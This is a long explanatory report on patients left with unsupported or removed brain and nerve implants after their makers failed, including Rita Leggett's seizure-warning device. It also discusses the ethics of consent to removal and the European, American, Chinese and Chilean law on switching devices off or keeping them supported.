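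The people who would have benefited most from standard connectors are the 3,000 or more with a spinal-cord stimulator from Nuvectra, which filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Other companies sold similar stimulators, but switching to one cost around $40,000 and required weeks of recovery. With a standard connector, a surgeon might have replaced only the pulse generator and left the electrodes in place. Pacemaker manufacturers voluntarily agreed on standard parts in the early 1990s. In a 2021 survey of surgeons who implant neurostimulators, 86% wanted standard connectors.

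The neurosurgeon Robert Levy, who had chaired Nuvectra's medical advisory board, now refuses to implant a new company's product unless the company guarantees in writing to support his patients if the business fails. Surgeons have some influence before the operation, when the company still wants them to use its product. But a company with no money can do little to keep its promise. Second Sight promised continued support in July 2019 and laid off most of its staff eight months later. A guarantee needs to be backed by money that the company's other creditors can't claim, so some people want a separate trust, or a law that gives implant users high priority in a bankruptcy.

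None of this would have restored Barbara Campbell's sight. Seeger instead needed the trial's sponsors to agree to a budget for batteries before her surgery.

### Would these duties stop new implants from being made?

The case against compulsory protection is that start-ups can't afford it. Most make no profit, and money in a trust fund can't pay for research. If investors have to cover decades of care for every patient, they may invest elsewhere, and people with no other treatment would go without a device that might have helped them. Peter Donato, then Realeve's interim chief executive, told Drew that he was not sure companies would pay for a safety net "unless, and until, the governments force it on us".

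Supporting an old device is expensive, especially per user when few people have it, because the engineers who understand it cost much the same whether it has 350 users or 35,000. If Second Sight had set aside $15,000 for each of 350 users, a tenth of the price of an Argus, it would have had about $5.3 million. That would have bought a lot of glasses and processors, but it would have funded Vivani's small neurostimulation business for only about two years at its 2025 rate of spending.

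But refusing to fund support leaves hospitals, insurers and patients to deal with the consequences. Seeger's hospital and Möllmann-Bohle's insurers each paid part of the cost, and Doerr was left not knowing whether he had a tumour. Abandonment can also deter innovation, because new devices need volunteers and surgeons as well as investors. Three of the six people who received Orion asked to have it removed, according to MedTech Dive. Another account comes from Benjamin Spencer, one of the six, who had been delighted to see his wife for the first time but told Strickland and Harris that he probably wouldn't have joined the trial if he had known what would happen to the company.

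Ronald Triolo, who runs the trial that French joined, hopes that companies will offer protection voluntarily because patients and doctors will prefer those that do. That could work for spinal-cord stimulators, where patients have a choice. It would not have helped people with cluster headaches or inherited blindness, who had only one implant available to them. For them, a compulsory fund that all manufacturers pay into is more promising. It would spread the cost of supporting a small group of users across the whole industry, and no company would lose business to a competitor by contributing. Large, stable companies would rightly object that they were paying for other companies' failures, although they also tend to buy the ideas that succeed.

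## Can people be made to give up an implant they agreed to return?

In some trials of experimental brain implants, participants sign a form saying that the device will be removed when the trial ends. By then, a participant may depend on the implant and want to keep it. The best-known such participant is Rita Leggett, an Australian woman who lost her seizure-warning implant in 2013 after its manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money.

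### Rita Leggett's three years with a warning

Leggett had had epilepsy since early childhood. During one seizure she fell down stairs and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. In November 2010, when she was 49, she became Patient 14 in the first human trial of NeuroVista's device. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) describes how a surgeon in Melbourne made a small hole in her skull and laid a silicone strip with 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain. Wires under the skin led to a transmitter in her chest, which sent the recordings to a handheld unit.

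The algorithm needed months of recordings before it could predict anything. At first the patients' signals looked so unlike either healthy or epileptic brain activity that the researchers nearly abandoned the trial. They later realised that the patients' brains were reacting to the surgery, and the disturbance settled after a couple of months. Once the device had recorded about half a dozen of Leggett's typical seizures, the researchers could tune the algorithm to her brain. After that, a red light on the handheld unit meant that a seizure was likely in about 15 minutes, which gave her time to take and absorb an anti-seizure drug.

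Leggett had been having about three seizures a month. During the two-year trial she had none, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. She could drive and see people, and she met and married her husband. She told Kenneally that she and the device "were calibrated together" and "became one". Kenneally reports that the device was remarkably effective for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. Another participant, Hannah Galvin, hated the constant warnings, which correctly predicted as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, and was enormously relieved when surgeons removed the implant.

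NeuroVista had spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, but investors were uneasy about a product that required surgery on the skull. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the company had closed and that the implant would have to come out. She tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. But the battery lasted only three years, and the company would not be there to replace it, repair a broken wire or help with an infection. The researchers let Leggett keep the implant for as long as they could, and she was the last participant to give it up.

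Many writers call the removal forced or non-voluntary, whereas the review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* says that Leggett ultimately consented. Both descriptions are partly true. She agreed to the operation, but only after learning that she could not have the working device she wanted.

She received no counselling after the trial, and her seizures came back. Nobody asked her how she felt about losing the implant until the philosopher Frederic Gilbert telephoned in 2015. Kenneally visited her in January 2020 and found that she still wept when she talked about the device, but was free of seizures again. Her seizures used to leave her too confused to notice the signs that came before them. After her time with the implant, she could recognise an odd feeling and take a pill, sometimes after asking her husband what he thought. She said she would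 love to have another implant.

Leggett appears in the literature under several names. What she told Gilbert matches the words of Patient 6 in the interview study published in 2017, and philosophers call her Patient R. A reader who mistakes these for three people will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

### Did the removal end a person?

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with Leggett over six years. It argues that a new person emerged from her union with the device, and that NeuroVista treated this person as less than a full legal person by overriding her objections to the removal. Ienca compared removing such an implant without consent to removing an organ, and the Star-Telegram reports his view that only medical necessity could justify it.

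The evidence doesn't support the literal claim that the implant made Leggett a numerically different person. She remembered her childhood and her life before the surgery, and she was still the mother of the same four children. After the removal she remembered the device and grieved for it, which she could not have done if the person who had used it no longer existed. The literal claim also implies that when the implant created a new person in 2010, it presumably ended the life of the woman who had volunteered for the trial, which no ethics committee should have allowed.

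The three researchers may have meant "new person" less literally. According to Kenneally, Gilbert doubts that the self exists, so he is unlikely to be defending the view that one self replaced another. The phrase could mean that Leggett had changed so much that somebody had to ask for her consent again. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't require a new person, since doctors ask the same patient for consent many times.

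Leggett felt like a new person, and nobody has good grounds to contradict her. But her experience was unusual even within the trial. Most of the six people Gilbert and colleagues interviewed for their 2017 study described more control over their daily lives, not a change in who they were. Judy Illes, who co-wrote that study, told The Day she didn't believe such implants change who a person is. Tubig and Gilbert acknowledge that writers on the subject often conflate identity, agency and related terms, which makes it unclear what the technology threatens.

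Gilbert, Ienca and Cook also make a weaker claim, that Leggett gained abilities from the device and lost them when it was removed. They call this "agential discontinuity", a break in her capacity to act and make decisions. The evidence for this claim is much better. Leggett could act on the device's warnings, so she could plan a day without fearing that a seizure would interrupt it. After the device was removed, she was having seizures again and doubted her own judgement.

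Even the weaker claim needs qualification. The paper calls the harm persistent, and Leggett's grief did last for years, but by 2020 she had regained much of the practical control by a different method. The claim also relies on one woman's account, and the benefit came from the information the device gave her. A drug that stopped her seizures might have given her the same freedom, although she would probably not have said that she and the drug had become one.

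### Consent to the implant and consent to its removal

Zhao and Lin try to explain why a participant's earlier agreement may not settle the matter, without claiming that she has become someone else. They ask whether she gave valid consent at the start, both to receiving the implant and to having it removed later, and whether her agreement to removal still has moral authority once the device has become part of how she lives. Her original consent can be valid even if the agreement to removal no longer has that authority.

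They think the problem arises when three conditions hold together:

1. The person agreed to a later removal before she could know what living with the implant would be like.
2. The implant has since changed her, so that her preferences, values or sense of herself differ in ways that matter morally.
3. Holding her to the agreement would harm her in a way she could not have fully appreciated when she signed.

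Childbirth, serious illness and mastectomy can also change people in ways they could not have foreseen, so Zhao and Lin add that a long-term BCI differs because it connects directly to the brain, its user may come to depend on it, and it may feel like part of the user's own ability to act. They rely partly on interviews with nine BCI users. One stopped saying "I move the robotic arm" and began saying "I moved my arm". Another got annoyed with themselves when the system carried out a wrong command. The second user's reaction is weak evidence that the BCI felt like part of them, since a pianist who plays a wrong note usually blames herself without thinking the piano is part of her.

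The ordinary rule that a patient can withdraw her consent to surgery before it happens answers much of Q2 without any of these conditions. The rule covers the removal of a brain implant, which is also surgery, and the patient doesn't have to show that anything has transformed her. The 2025 review cites Gilbert and two other ethicists for the view that consent to implantation never amounts to consent to removal, even if the patient was told about the risk of infection beforehand and now has an infection.

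Zhao and Lin's proposals are weaker than this rule in one respect. They would give a capable participant's current preference "substantial weight", and under their model consent form the final decision "will be made in consultation with you". When a capable patient refuses any other operation, her refusal is binding. Their analysis is more useful on the separate question of what a trial should do for someone who wants to keep the implant.

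Zhao and Lin propose three reforms. Researchers would ask for consent again when the participant has learnt to control the device, when she reports that it has significantly affected her life, as the trial nears its end, and whenever she says she wants to keep the device or have it removed. An ethics panel that included someone independent of the research team would follow each participant. They estimate that this would add three or four reviews over several years. Finally, consent forms would make clear that leaving a study does not automatically mean having the implant removed. At present, a participant may think she has to choose between staying in the research and losing the device.

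For deciding individual cases, they set out five steps:

1. Find out whether the participant depends on the device or feels that it is part of her. If neither is true, the trial can end as planned.
2. Ask whether keeping it would create a serious medical risk that doctors could not manage, and compare this with the harm of removing it.
3. Establish what she wants now, whether she has decision-making capacity and whether anyone is putting pressure on her. If she is unsure, give her time and support instead of appointing someone to decide for her.
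4. Check whether anyone can replace batteries, update software and monitor her health, and name those responsible.
5. If she wants to keep the device and doing so is safe and feasible, let her keep it. If it is unsafe or infeasible, remove it and provide psychological support.

These steps would probably not have prevented the removal of Leggett's implant. She depended on it and wanted to keep it, but her case would have failed at the fourth step because NeuroVista no longer existed. The procedure would have given her counselling and an acknowledgement of her loss, which is more than she got, but it would still have recommended removal.

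The procedure is also unclear about a participant who would accept an unsupported device. Under step four, she should hear about the risks and the decision should then be "revisited", which seems to leave room for keeping the device. Under step five, removal should go ahead. Zhao and Lin are similarly inconsistent about their default of keeping an implant that has become part of someone's life. They first say that only clear evidence of a serious health risk could defeat this default, but later they also count cost, obsolescence and psychological dependence against it.

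The concern about defaults is still reasonable. The Chinese province of Hubei lists a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI but has no corresponding arrangement for people who want to keep one. The price alone is weak evidence that people are pressured into removal, because those who want their implants out need that service. But a hospital that has a procedure for removal and none for continued support will find removal easier to arrange.

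### Does it matter whether the device was part of her mind?

Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, argue that the removal violated Leggett's rights, including her right to mental integrity. They say the device could be part of her mind if the extended mind thesis is true, because it was always with her, she trusted and relied on it, and its warnings fed directly into her decisions. If thinking happens only in the brain, they say, the device supported her mind from outside.

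Cassinadri and Ienca find that either theory can fit her case and that, under both, removing the device raises concerns about her rights. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis, although Zhao and Lin's summary can suggest that it does by describing the device as a constitutive part of her mind. If the device only supported her mind, Cassinadri and Ienca need evidence that losing it harmed her, and they can cite her grief and the loss of control over her daily life.

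It is harder to establish a duty to keep the device working than a right not to have it taken away. In a summary of the paper for a BMJ blog, Cassinadri and Ienca write that these proposed "neurorights", whose legal status is disputed, give strong grounds for continued maintenance of devices that support the mind. They think the extended mind thesis strengthens the duty of sponsors and investigators to provide it. But someone has to be able to carry out that duty. Leggett's sponsor had closed, and her investigators had no replacement battery to give her.

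### What the published record can show

The 2025 review is the broadest survey of why people lose or give up their implants. Its researchers searched eight databases in September 2023 and included 100 publications. Of these, 83 cited medical complications as a reason for removal, and 67 mentioned infection. Hardware faults appeared in 44 and lack of benefit in 26. Only seven discussed identity as an important issue.

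These are proportions of publications, so they do not show that 83% of removals are for medical reasons or that 7% of people feel a change of identity. A surgeon who reports on infections in several hundred patients has no reason to ask whether any felt the implant had become part of them. Three-quarters of the publications were medical, 66 concerned deep brain stimulation, and only seven concerned BCIs. In 44 of the 100, words such as "explantation" could mean replacing a battery or another part as well as permanent removal.

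The review gives infection figures from 1.6% to 46.7%, but the higher one comes from a study of people with Tourette syndrome who had had their electrodes removed. It is probably the share of those removals that involved an infection, not how often people with implants get one.

The count of seven is also an unreliable measure of the evidence about identity. The review left out case reports with four patients or fewer, where an unusual experience is most likely to appear, though it did include the 2023 paper about Leggett. At least two of the seven publications share an author, Gilbert, and some are ethical arguments rather than studies of patients. More importantly, none of the 100 publications systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after removal. Neither the small number nor Leggett's case can therefore show how common such harm is.

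The review suggests that Leggett's situation was unlike those doctors usually write about. In most of the publications, something was wrong with the patient's body or the hardware, but her implant was still working and helping her.

### The case for taking the implant back

People who join a first human trial know they are in an experiment. Researchers have not yet shown that the device works, which is one reason, according to the review, that ethics boards may consider removal the proper ending. The end date also helps make the trial possible. If participants can accept the benefits of an agreement and later drop the part that has become painful, researchers can't rely on any agreement. Holding adults to what they signed is one way of taking their decisions seriously. Leggett had a much better life for three years, which she might never have had if NeuroVista had first needed to guarantee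 lifelong support.

An implant without support can also injure its user. Electrodes can move, scar tissue can form around them, and an infection can start years after the research team has dispersed. Old hardware may prevent the user from having a newer implant. Warning devices pose a particular danger because users assume they are safe when no warning appears. If Leggett's algorithm had become less accurate unchecked, she might have driven or taken a bath just before a seizure because the red light had not come on. Removing an implant while its designers are still available is safer than having a surgeon who doesn't know the device remove it in an emergency.

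A user's wish to keep an implant is not always a good guide to her interests either. Kenneally describes a woman in a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression who felt detached from herself after surgery and soon became suicidal. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant. She refused because she thought she had not yet had a chance to experience its full benefits, and they told her she was not competent to decide. Gilbert, who received long and coherent emails from her, thought removal would arguably violate her human rights, but her doctors had to consider that she might die if the implant stayed in.

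The last argument is that a duty to support every participant for life would harm future patients, because fewer investors would pay for a first trial. NeuroVista's $70 million, which includes the cost of developing its device, already comes to about $4.7 million for each of the 15 people who received it. Lifetime support would also cost more when a device worked well, because the participants it helps most are the most likely to insist on keeping it. Sponsors might respond by excluding anyone likely to become dependent on the implant, who may be the people with the most to gain. Some ethicists cited in the review therefore hold that researchers' duties after a trial must not make research unsustainable.

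### Refusing an operation and asking for support

A participant who wants to keep her implant may be refusing an operation to remove it or asking somebody to keep it working. The arguments for return clauses are much stronger as reasons to deny her that support than as reasons to make her have the operation.

A signature from years earlier is a poor reason to operate on a capable adult who now says no. Someone who has promised to donate a kidney can back out on the morning of the surgery, even if the promise was well informed and another person was counting on it. The participant may also not have fully understood the terms she signed. In one interview study covered by the review, a participant in a brain-implant trial said he "did not really focus on the end" because he was hoping for relief.

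The danger of unsupported hardware is a good reason to advise removal, but capable people may accept risks to themselves. Barbara Campbell kept her dead retinal implant because she thought surgery was the greater risk. An infection that could spread to the brain is a much more urgent reason to operate, and doctors should press the patient hard to agree. The review objects that talk of "forced explantation" in such cases overlooks doctors' duty to prevent unnecessary harm. It is right that recommending removal is not in itself coercive, but threatening to withdraw all follow-up care from a participant who refused would be.

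The sponsor can also switch the implant off and leave it in place, which the review lists as one way a trial can end. This avoids an operation and the cost of new batteries. The user no longer risks trusting a faulty warning, and a new owner could restart the device if the hardware still works. The user still needs a doctor who can treat infections and advise on scans, and she may be unable to have a newer implant.

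Leaving the implant in place but unpowered may be the best compromise for someone whose main objection is to more surgery. It would have done little for Leggett, who said that switching the device off was "the beginning of a mourning period". She missed its warnings, which an unpowered implant could not have given her.

Keeping that ability would have required a battery, engineers and money, and a participant can't reasonably expect a sponsor to provide these for ever. Zhao and Lin accept this and borrow the idea of "moral entanglement" from Goering and two colleagues, who argue that researchers take on responsibilities when they help someone become dependent on a device and watch it improve her life. In Zhao and Lin's version, those responsibilities include a careful ending but not indefinite support.

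A sponsor could set aside money in advance to end a trial carefully. In one study in the review, removing a deep brain stimulator cost an average of $12,729. At that price, removal for all 15 NeuroVista participants would have cost about $191,000, less than 0.3% of what the company spent. NeuroVista's device was different and could have cost more to remove, but even a fund several times that size would not have made the trial impossible. The fund could have paid for removal for participants who wanted it, as Galvin did, and for counselling and medical follow-up for everyone.

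The researchers could also have used the implant's last months to prepare Leggett for losing it. She later learnt, without the device, to recognise the feeling that came before a seizure. While it was still working, she could have guessed when a seizure was coming and checked against the red light. This might not have worked for every participant, since some people with epilepsy can't tell even afterwards that they have had a seizure.

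## What do the rules say about turning a device off or keeping it on?

American and English law give a mentally capable adult a strong right to have a medical device switched off, but at best a weak right to have it kept on. Participants in brain-implant trials are in much the same position. They can leave a trial whenever they like, but they usually can't make anyone keep their implants working.

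### Switching off a ventilator or a pacemaker

In 2002 the High Court in London heard the case of Ms B, a woman paralysed from the neck down who wanted her doctors to turn off her ventilator, which they were unwilling to do. The judge found that she had mental capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. She moved to another hospital, where doctors stopped the ventilator and she died.

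Doctors apply the same reasoning to devices inside the chest. A pacemaker prompts a heart that beats too slowly, and an implantable defibrillator shocks a heart that beats in a dangerous rhythm. In 2010 the Heart Rhythm Society, an American body of heart specialists, stated that patients who are able to make their own medical decisions may ask doctors to deactivate either device, whether or not they are dying. A doctor who objects for reasons of conscience can decline but should involve a colleague who is willing.

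Turning off a defibrillator is easier to justify than turning off a pacemaker. A dying person's heart may trigger repeated shocks from a defibrillator, which hurt without preventing death. A pacemaker causes no pain, and a patient whose heart depends on it may die within minutes of it being turned off.

The main argument for allowing both is that a working device is ongoing treatment, which requires the patient's ongoing consent. If agreeing to a pacemaker meant agreeing to it for life, some people who would benefit might refuse to try one. Defenders add that the patient dies of heart disease, which the device had been holding off. A lethal injection is different because it would kill even a healthy person.

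### When the device seems like part of the body

Some doctors and ethicists accept all this for ventilators but not for pacemakers. They see a pacemaker that has set the heart's rhythm for years as more like a transplanted kidney than an external treatment. Few people think the right to refuse treatment would let a patient have a surgeon disable a transplanted kidney. On this view, a doctor who turns off the pacemaker would be damaging a working part of the body, and the patient would die of the damage.

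The usual reply is that a pacemaker, unlike an organ, needs new batteries and outside programming, and cannot grow or heal. These differences are real, but engineers could remove some of them. An implant that charged itself and chose its own settings would be much more like a kidney, and it would be strange if a patient lost the right to refuse it because of those improvements.

A better reply is that patients should have authority over their own bodies, so if the pacemaker has become part of the patient's body, other people need an even stronger reason to run it against the patient's will. A doctor still wouldn't be obliged to help turn it off, since surgeons can refuse to remove healthy organs. Calling a device part of the body therefore gives the patient more protection against others who want to stop it, but a weaker claim to help with stopping it.

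American law already protects some objects in this way. Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, a law-review article by a lawyer and a neurologist, note that a person can sue for battery when someone offensively touches their cane or the phone in their hand. By the same logic, a stranger who used a clinician's programmer to switch off a person's stimulator might commit battery without touching their skin. This logic is harder to apply to a company that lets its software lapse, because the company doesn't touch anything.

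### From the heart to the brain

The right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on which organ the device serves. A person with deep brain stimulation (DBS) who is capable of making the decision can have the stimulator turned off, even if their doctors think this is unwise. Many can turn it off themselves with a handset, which pacemaker patients don't have.

The practice is harder to apply to brain stimulators in other ways. A stimulator can alter the patient's judgement about the device itself, as it did for the man who gambled away his family's savings, so doctors have more reason to check capacity with the device on and with it off. Withdrawal syndrome in Parkinson's takes hours or days to set in, and doctors can usually restart the device during that time, which gives the patient a chance to change their mind that a pacemaker patient may not get. But the patient may soon be too confused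 to ask, so patient and doctors should agree beforehand what the doctors will do if that happens.

The right to have a device switched off does not include the right to have it removed. Removal requires another operation, and a surgeon who thinks it too dangerous can decline.

English law gives patients more power to refuse treatment than to demand it. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult can make an advance decision to refuse treatment, including life-sustaining treatment if the decision is written, signed and witnessed. Nobody can use an advance decision to demand treatment, and in the *Burke* case of 2005 the Court of Appeal held that patients can't insist on a treatment their doctors consider inappropriate.

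The same judgment does protect some people who want a device left on. The court said that a doctor who stopped life-prolonging treatment against a competent patient's wishes, in order to end the patient's life, would have no defence to a charge of murder. That should deter anyone from switching off the stimulator of a patient who needs it to survive. It doesn't protect the patient from a manufacturer that stops making the batteries, because the manufacturer doesn't intend to end the patient's life.

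### A stop button that must be safe

The European Union regulates the off switch on implants that contain AI. Its AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to give the people overseeing them a stop button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the direct application of the high-risk rules. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a guide by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, reports that the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep these devices within the Act's full scope.

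For implants, much depends on which state is considered safe. For a Parkinson's stimulator, the safe state would usually be a fixed level of stimulation rather than no current. A speech decoder can safely go silent unless its user needs it to call for help.

The Act refers to the people assigned to oversee the system. A hospital could assign its clinicians, so the patient isn't guaranteed control of the button. The Act also probably doesn't cover Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. A speech decoder that learns from its user is much more clearly covered.

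### What American law offers a user who wants support

No single American law covers brain implants. Saver and Saver examine the rules on devices, research, negligence and contracts, and find that they offer little help to a user whose device is no longer supported.

The FDA approves a device if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The riskiest devices generally need clinical trials. Others can qualify, often without a new trial, if they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Neither route clearly requires the agency to consider what will happen to users if the manufacturer stops supporting the device. The closest protection is FDA guidance that researchers should treat urgent medical conditions related to a study, even after the study ends, which would help a participant with an infected wound more than one who needs new software.

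Supervision after approval is patchy. According to one investigation that Saver and Saver cite, companies had not completed and published about two-thirds of the planned follow-up studies of high-risk devices within eight to ten years of approval. Another analysis found that recalls of neural implants began an average of 15 years after approval. Hospitals have to report deaths, serious injuries and major malfunctions, but individual doctors and patients don't have to. A recall wouldn't help an abandoned user anyway, because it takes a product off the market without making anyone maintain the implants already in use.

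A user could sue, but the usual claims against doctors and researchers have serious weaknesses:

- **Informed consent.** If the doctor warned the patient that support might end, the doctor has generally done what the law requires, even if the patient later suffers for it.
- **Malpractice.** Courts usually compare a doctor with other doctors. Since few of them arrange long-term support, failing to arrange it doesn't clearly fall below the standard.
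- **Abandoning a patient.** Doctors can end the relationship if they give notice and time to find someone else. Some states allow a claim only if the patient was at a critical stage, and it is unclear whether the duty applies to researchers at all.

Malpractice claims also tend to fail without a clear physical injury. A person in Parkinson's withdrawal could show one, but someone who had lost the use of a speech decoder might be able to show only isolation and a lost job.

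### The patients who sued Amgen

A broken promise is often no better as a basis for a claim, and Saver and Saver use two cases about an experimental Parkinson's drug to explain why. Amgen tested the drug in people who had surgery to place tubes that would carry it into their brains. The company ended its trials after disappointing results. Some participants were sure that the drug worked for them, and one said it "gave me back my life". The FDA told Amgen that it could keep supplying certain patients, but the company declined.

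Several participants sued Amgen. Their consent form had said they could choose to continue the drug for another 24 months, and one researcher had told them that Amgen would keep providing it if it was at all effective. The courts ruled for Amgen in 2005 and 2006. The participants had an agreement with the researchers, and Amgen had a separate one with the researchers and their universities, so Amgen, which controlled the drug, had made no promise to the participants.

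Saver and Saver expect courts to reason in the same way about implants. A manufacturer that writes directly to its users may be at greater legal risk. In a letter of July 2019, Second Sight promised Argus users continued support. That promise might have given them a stronger argument than Amgen's patients had, but a claim against a company that has run out of money may be worth very little.

Federal research rules do more for people who want to leave a trial than for those who want to keep the device they received in it. Researchers must tell participants how long the study should last, that they can stop at any time, and when the researchers might end their participation without their consent. They don't have to explain that a sponsor may withdraw for business reasons. A consent form from a depression trial at Emory University said that participants or their insurers would pay for operations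 to replace batteries. Saver and Saver think such a brief statement probably complies with the rules.

Many participants don't take in even what the form tells them. In one study, about a third couldn't remember discussing post-trial access to the device when asked within a few weeks of the conversation. The ethics boards that approve trials could insist on a proper plan, but once a trial is over, they can do little more than threaten to reject the same team's next study.

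### Six months' notice in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024) added Article 10a to the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers have had to follow the article since January 2025. It applies when a manufacturer expects to interrupt or end the supply of a device and can reasonably foresee a risk of serious harm to patients or public health.

The manufacturer must normally notify its national regulator, and the distributors, hospitals and health professionals it supplies directly, at least six months before supply ends. It must also tell the regulator why supply is ending. The regulator alerts its counterparts in other countries and the Commission, and distributors pass the warning down the chain to hospitals and clinicians.

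Article 10a lists the people manufacturers must warn, but patients are not among them. When Second Sight wound down in 2020, the company told Jeroen Perk nothing. Under Article 10a, he would still have depended on his clinic to pass on the news. A company that suddenly ran out of money would surely also try to use the notice period's exception for "exceptional circumstances".

Article 10a also doesn't require anyone to keep supplying the device, and its wording doesn't fit implants well. A company that stops selling replacement stimulators is clearly ending supply, but it is less clear that a company does so when it closes the helpline for implants it has already sold or stops updating their software. The regulation's preamble does recognise that patients can be harmed because they depend on a device or have no suitable alternative, and both are often true of people with brain implants.

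The European Commission revised its guidance on Article 10a in *Q&A Obligation to inform in case of interruption or discontinuation of supply* (2026). According to Van Garsse's *Revision of Q&A on Supply Interruption/Discontinuation Under Article 10a MDR/IVDR* (2026), the revision ties the guidance more closely to a decision tree for assessing disruptions. That should make companies' judgements more consistent, but guidance can't add a duty that the law doesn't contain.

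The European Parliament was still considering a larger reform in late 2026. The Commission proposed it in December 2025 to simplify the rules and speed up access to new products, according to Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026). It would have the European Medicines Agency draw up a list of critical devices and would create an IT tool for sharing information about interrupted supply, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Commission proposes much anticipated MDR and IVDR revision*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Better information would help regulators find substitutes for some devices, but not for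 an implant like Argus, which had no competitor.

### What sponsors owe after a trial

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, comes closest to requiring that a device be kept on. Under paragraph 34, sponsors and researchers must arrange post-trial care, before the trial starts, for participants who will still need an intervention "identified as beneficial and reasonably safe in the trial". Researchers, health systems or governments can provide that care. The Declaration is not a treaty, so a participant can't normally sue under it alone, but an ethics board can make compliance a condition of approving a study.

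The condition about benefit is hard to apply when a device helps some participants but not others. St. Jude Medical's BROADEN trial tested deep brain stimulation for severe depression. The company stopped the study after six months of results showed no significant advantage over the control group, but 44 participants thought they had benefited and asked to keep their implants. The company had agreed to pay for either removal or rechargeable batteries, but not for maintenance or further surgery, which some participants couldn't afford. Under paragraph 34, it owed the 44 participants nothing if benefit is judged by the average result, but a good deal if it is judged by their own experience.

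Saver and Saver point out that the Declaration also doesn't say how long support should last or who should take the lead in paying. They are cautious about reading too much into it. In their view, participants deserve something in return for taking risks for others, but helping them move to standard treatment might be enough. Other people with the same illness wanted to join the trial and couldn't, and money spent on lifelong support for participants can't be spent on them. This argument is stronger where a standard treatment exists. The BROADEN participants had severe depression, and an offer to go back to treatments that had already failed would be worth little to them.

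China has issued three sets of ethical guidelines that bear on implants. Zhao and Lin describe the 2024 guidelines on brain-computer interface research as a statement of principles, including autonomy, minimum harm and fairness. The second set, from July 2025, covers brain data, privacy and the weighing of risks in medical research on neurotechnology. The third, from January 2026, sets standards for ethics committees that review clinical research on brain-computer interfaces. All three are guidance for researchers and reviewers, and none is a statute that gives a user a claim against a manufacturer.

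Zhao and Lin checked these guidelines for provisions on managing devices after a trial and on renewing consent. They conclude that the guidelines do not settle whether consent to removal still holds once a participant relies on the implant. This gap matters more now that the NEO implant is on the market, because research guidelines may not help people who receive an implant as ordinary patients.

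### Mental integrity as a legal right

*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) traces the human right to mental integrity to Article 5(1) of the American Convention on Human Rights and, more recently, Article 3(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Neither article mentions medical devices or their withdrawal. The Convention binds the states that have ratified it, which the United States has not. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

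Bublitz and colleagues say that states have to respect, protect and fulfil such rights. For someone with a brain implant, respecting the right would mean that a public hospital may not switch the implant off without consent or some other legal justification. Protecting the right could mean passing a law to stop a manufacturer from disabling the implant remotely. Fulfilling it might conceivably mean paying for a new battery, but that duty is the hardest of the three to establish, and they write that the right's "precise contours still need to be drawn".

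They also argue that a company should not be able to own part of a person. Since the abolition of slavery, the law has held that nobody can own another person's body, and they want this principle to cover implants that have merged with the body and the AI that runs them. They are most immediately concerned about consumer implants with app stores and monthly subscriptions, which they want kept off the market until researchers understand the effects on the mind. If courts also applied the principle to medical implants, a sponsor would find it hard to demand its device back. Owning the implant would have helped Markus Möllmann-Bohle, who needed to repair his, more than Carol Seeger, who needed somebody to pay for an operation.

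Chile went further than any other country in 2021, when it amended its constitution to say that science and technology must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also directs lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. It is binding law, and the Supreme Court applied it in 2023 when it ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells a headset for recording brain activity, to delete the data of a former senator, Guido Girardi. But Girardi wanted the company to stop using his data. The amendment doesn't mention users who want a company to keep their device running, and the ruling gives little guidance on how a court would treat them.

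The newest text is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, from November 2025. Zhao and Lin call it the world's first and say it sets out principles to safeguard mental integrity and cognitive liberty, meaning people's freedom to control their own minds. UNESCO recommendations are addressed to governments and are not binding treaties. A user could not enforce any provision it may have on abandoned devices against a manufacturer unless a country wrote that provision into law.

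### Are new rights necessary?

Some campaigners want new human rights for the brain, which they call neurorights. These usually include mental privacy, personal identity and free will. Christoph Bublitz, the legal scholar who led the 2025 article, argued in 2022 that states should not adopt the rights proposed by one leading campaign. He thought these rights treated the brain as special without good reason, and that lawyers should instead develop existing rights such as privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity. Saver and Saver quote him asking what makes brain data different from a log of someone's Google searches, which the law can already protect as sensitive.

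Supporters of neurorights reply that the existing rights are too general. A judge can't easily tell from the words "mental integrity" whether a company may end support for a speech decoder, and users could wait years for a court to decide. With a specific right, manufacturers would also know their obligations before they design a product. Bublitz and his colleagues' remark about contours supports part of this reply, but it doesn't show that the missing detail has to come from a new human right. An ordinary statute could supply it and would be easier for lawmakers to change as the technology develops.

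For people who lose a working device, both sides have concentrated on the easier half of the problem. A right to personal identity seems to fit Rita Leggett's case closely, but it would not have kept her implant running. She needed the duty to keep it running to fall on someone who still existed and could afford to do it.

Such a duty could also cover implants outside the brain. Saver and Saver warn that singling out neural implants could discourage companies from developing them, and note that people also grow deeply attached to artificial limbs and heart devices. Users of Autonomic Technologies' cheek implant needed parts and software as much as people with electrodes in their brains did. A law covering all abandoned implants would help both groups without requiring anyone to prove that a device had become part of a person's mind.

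### Who can order what

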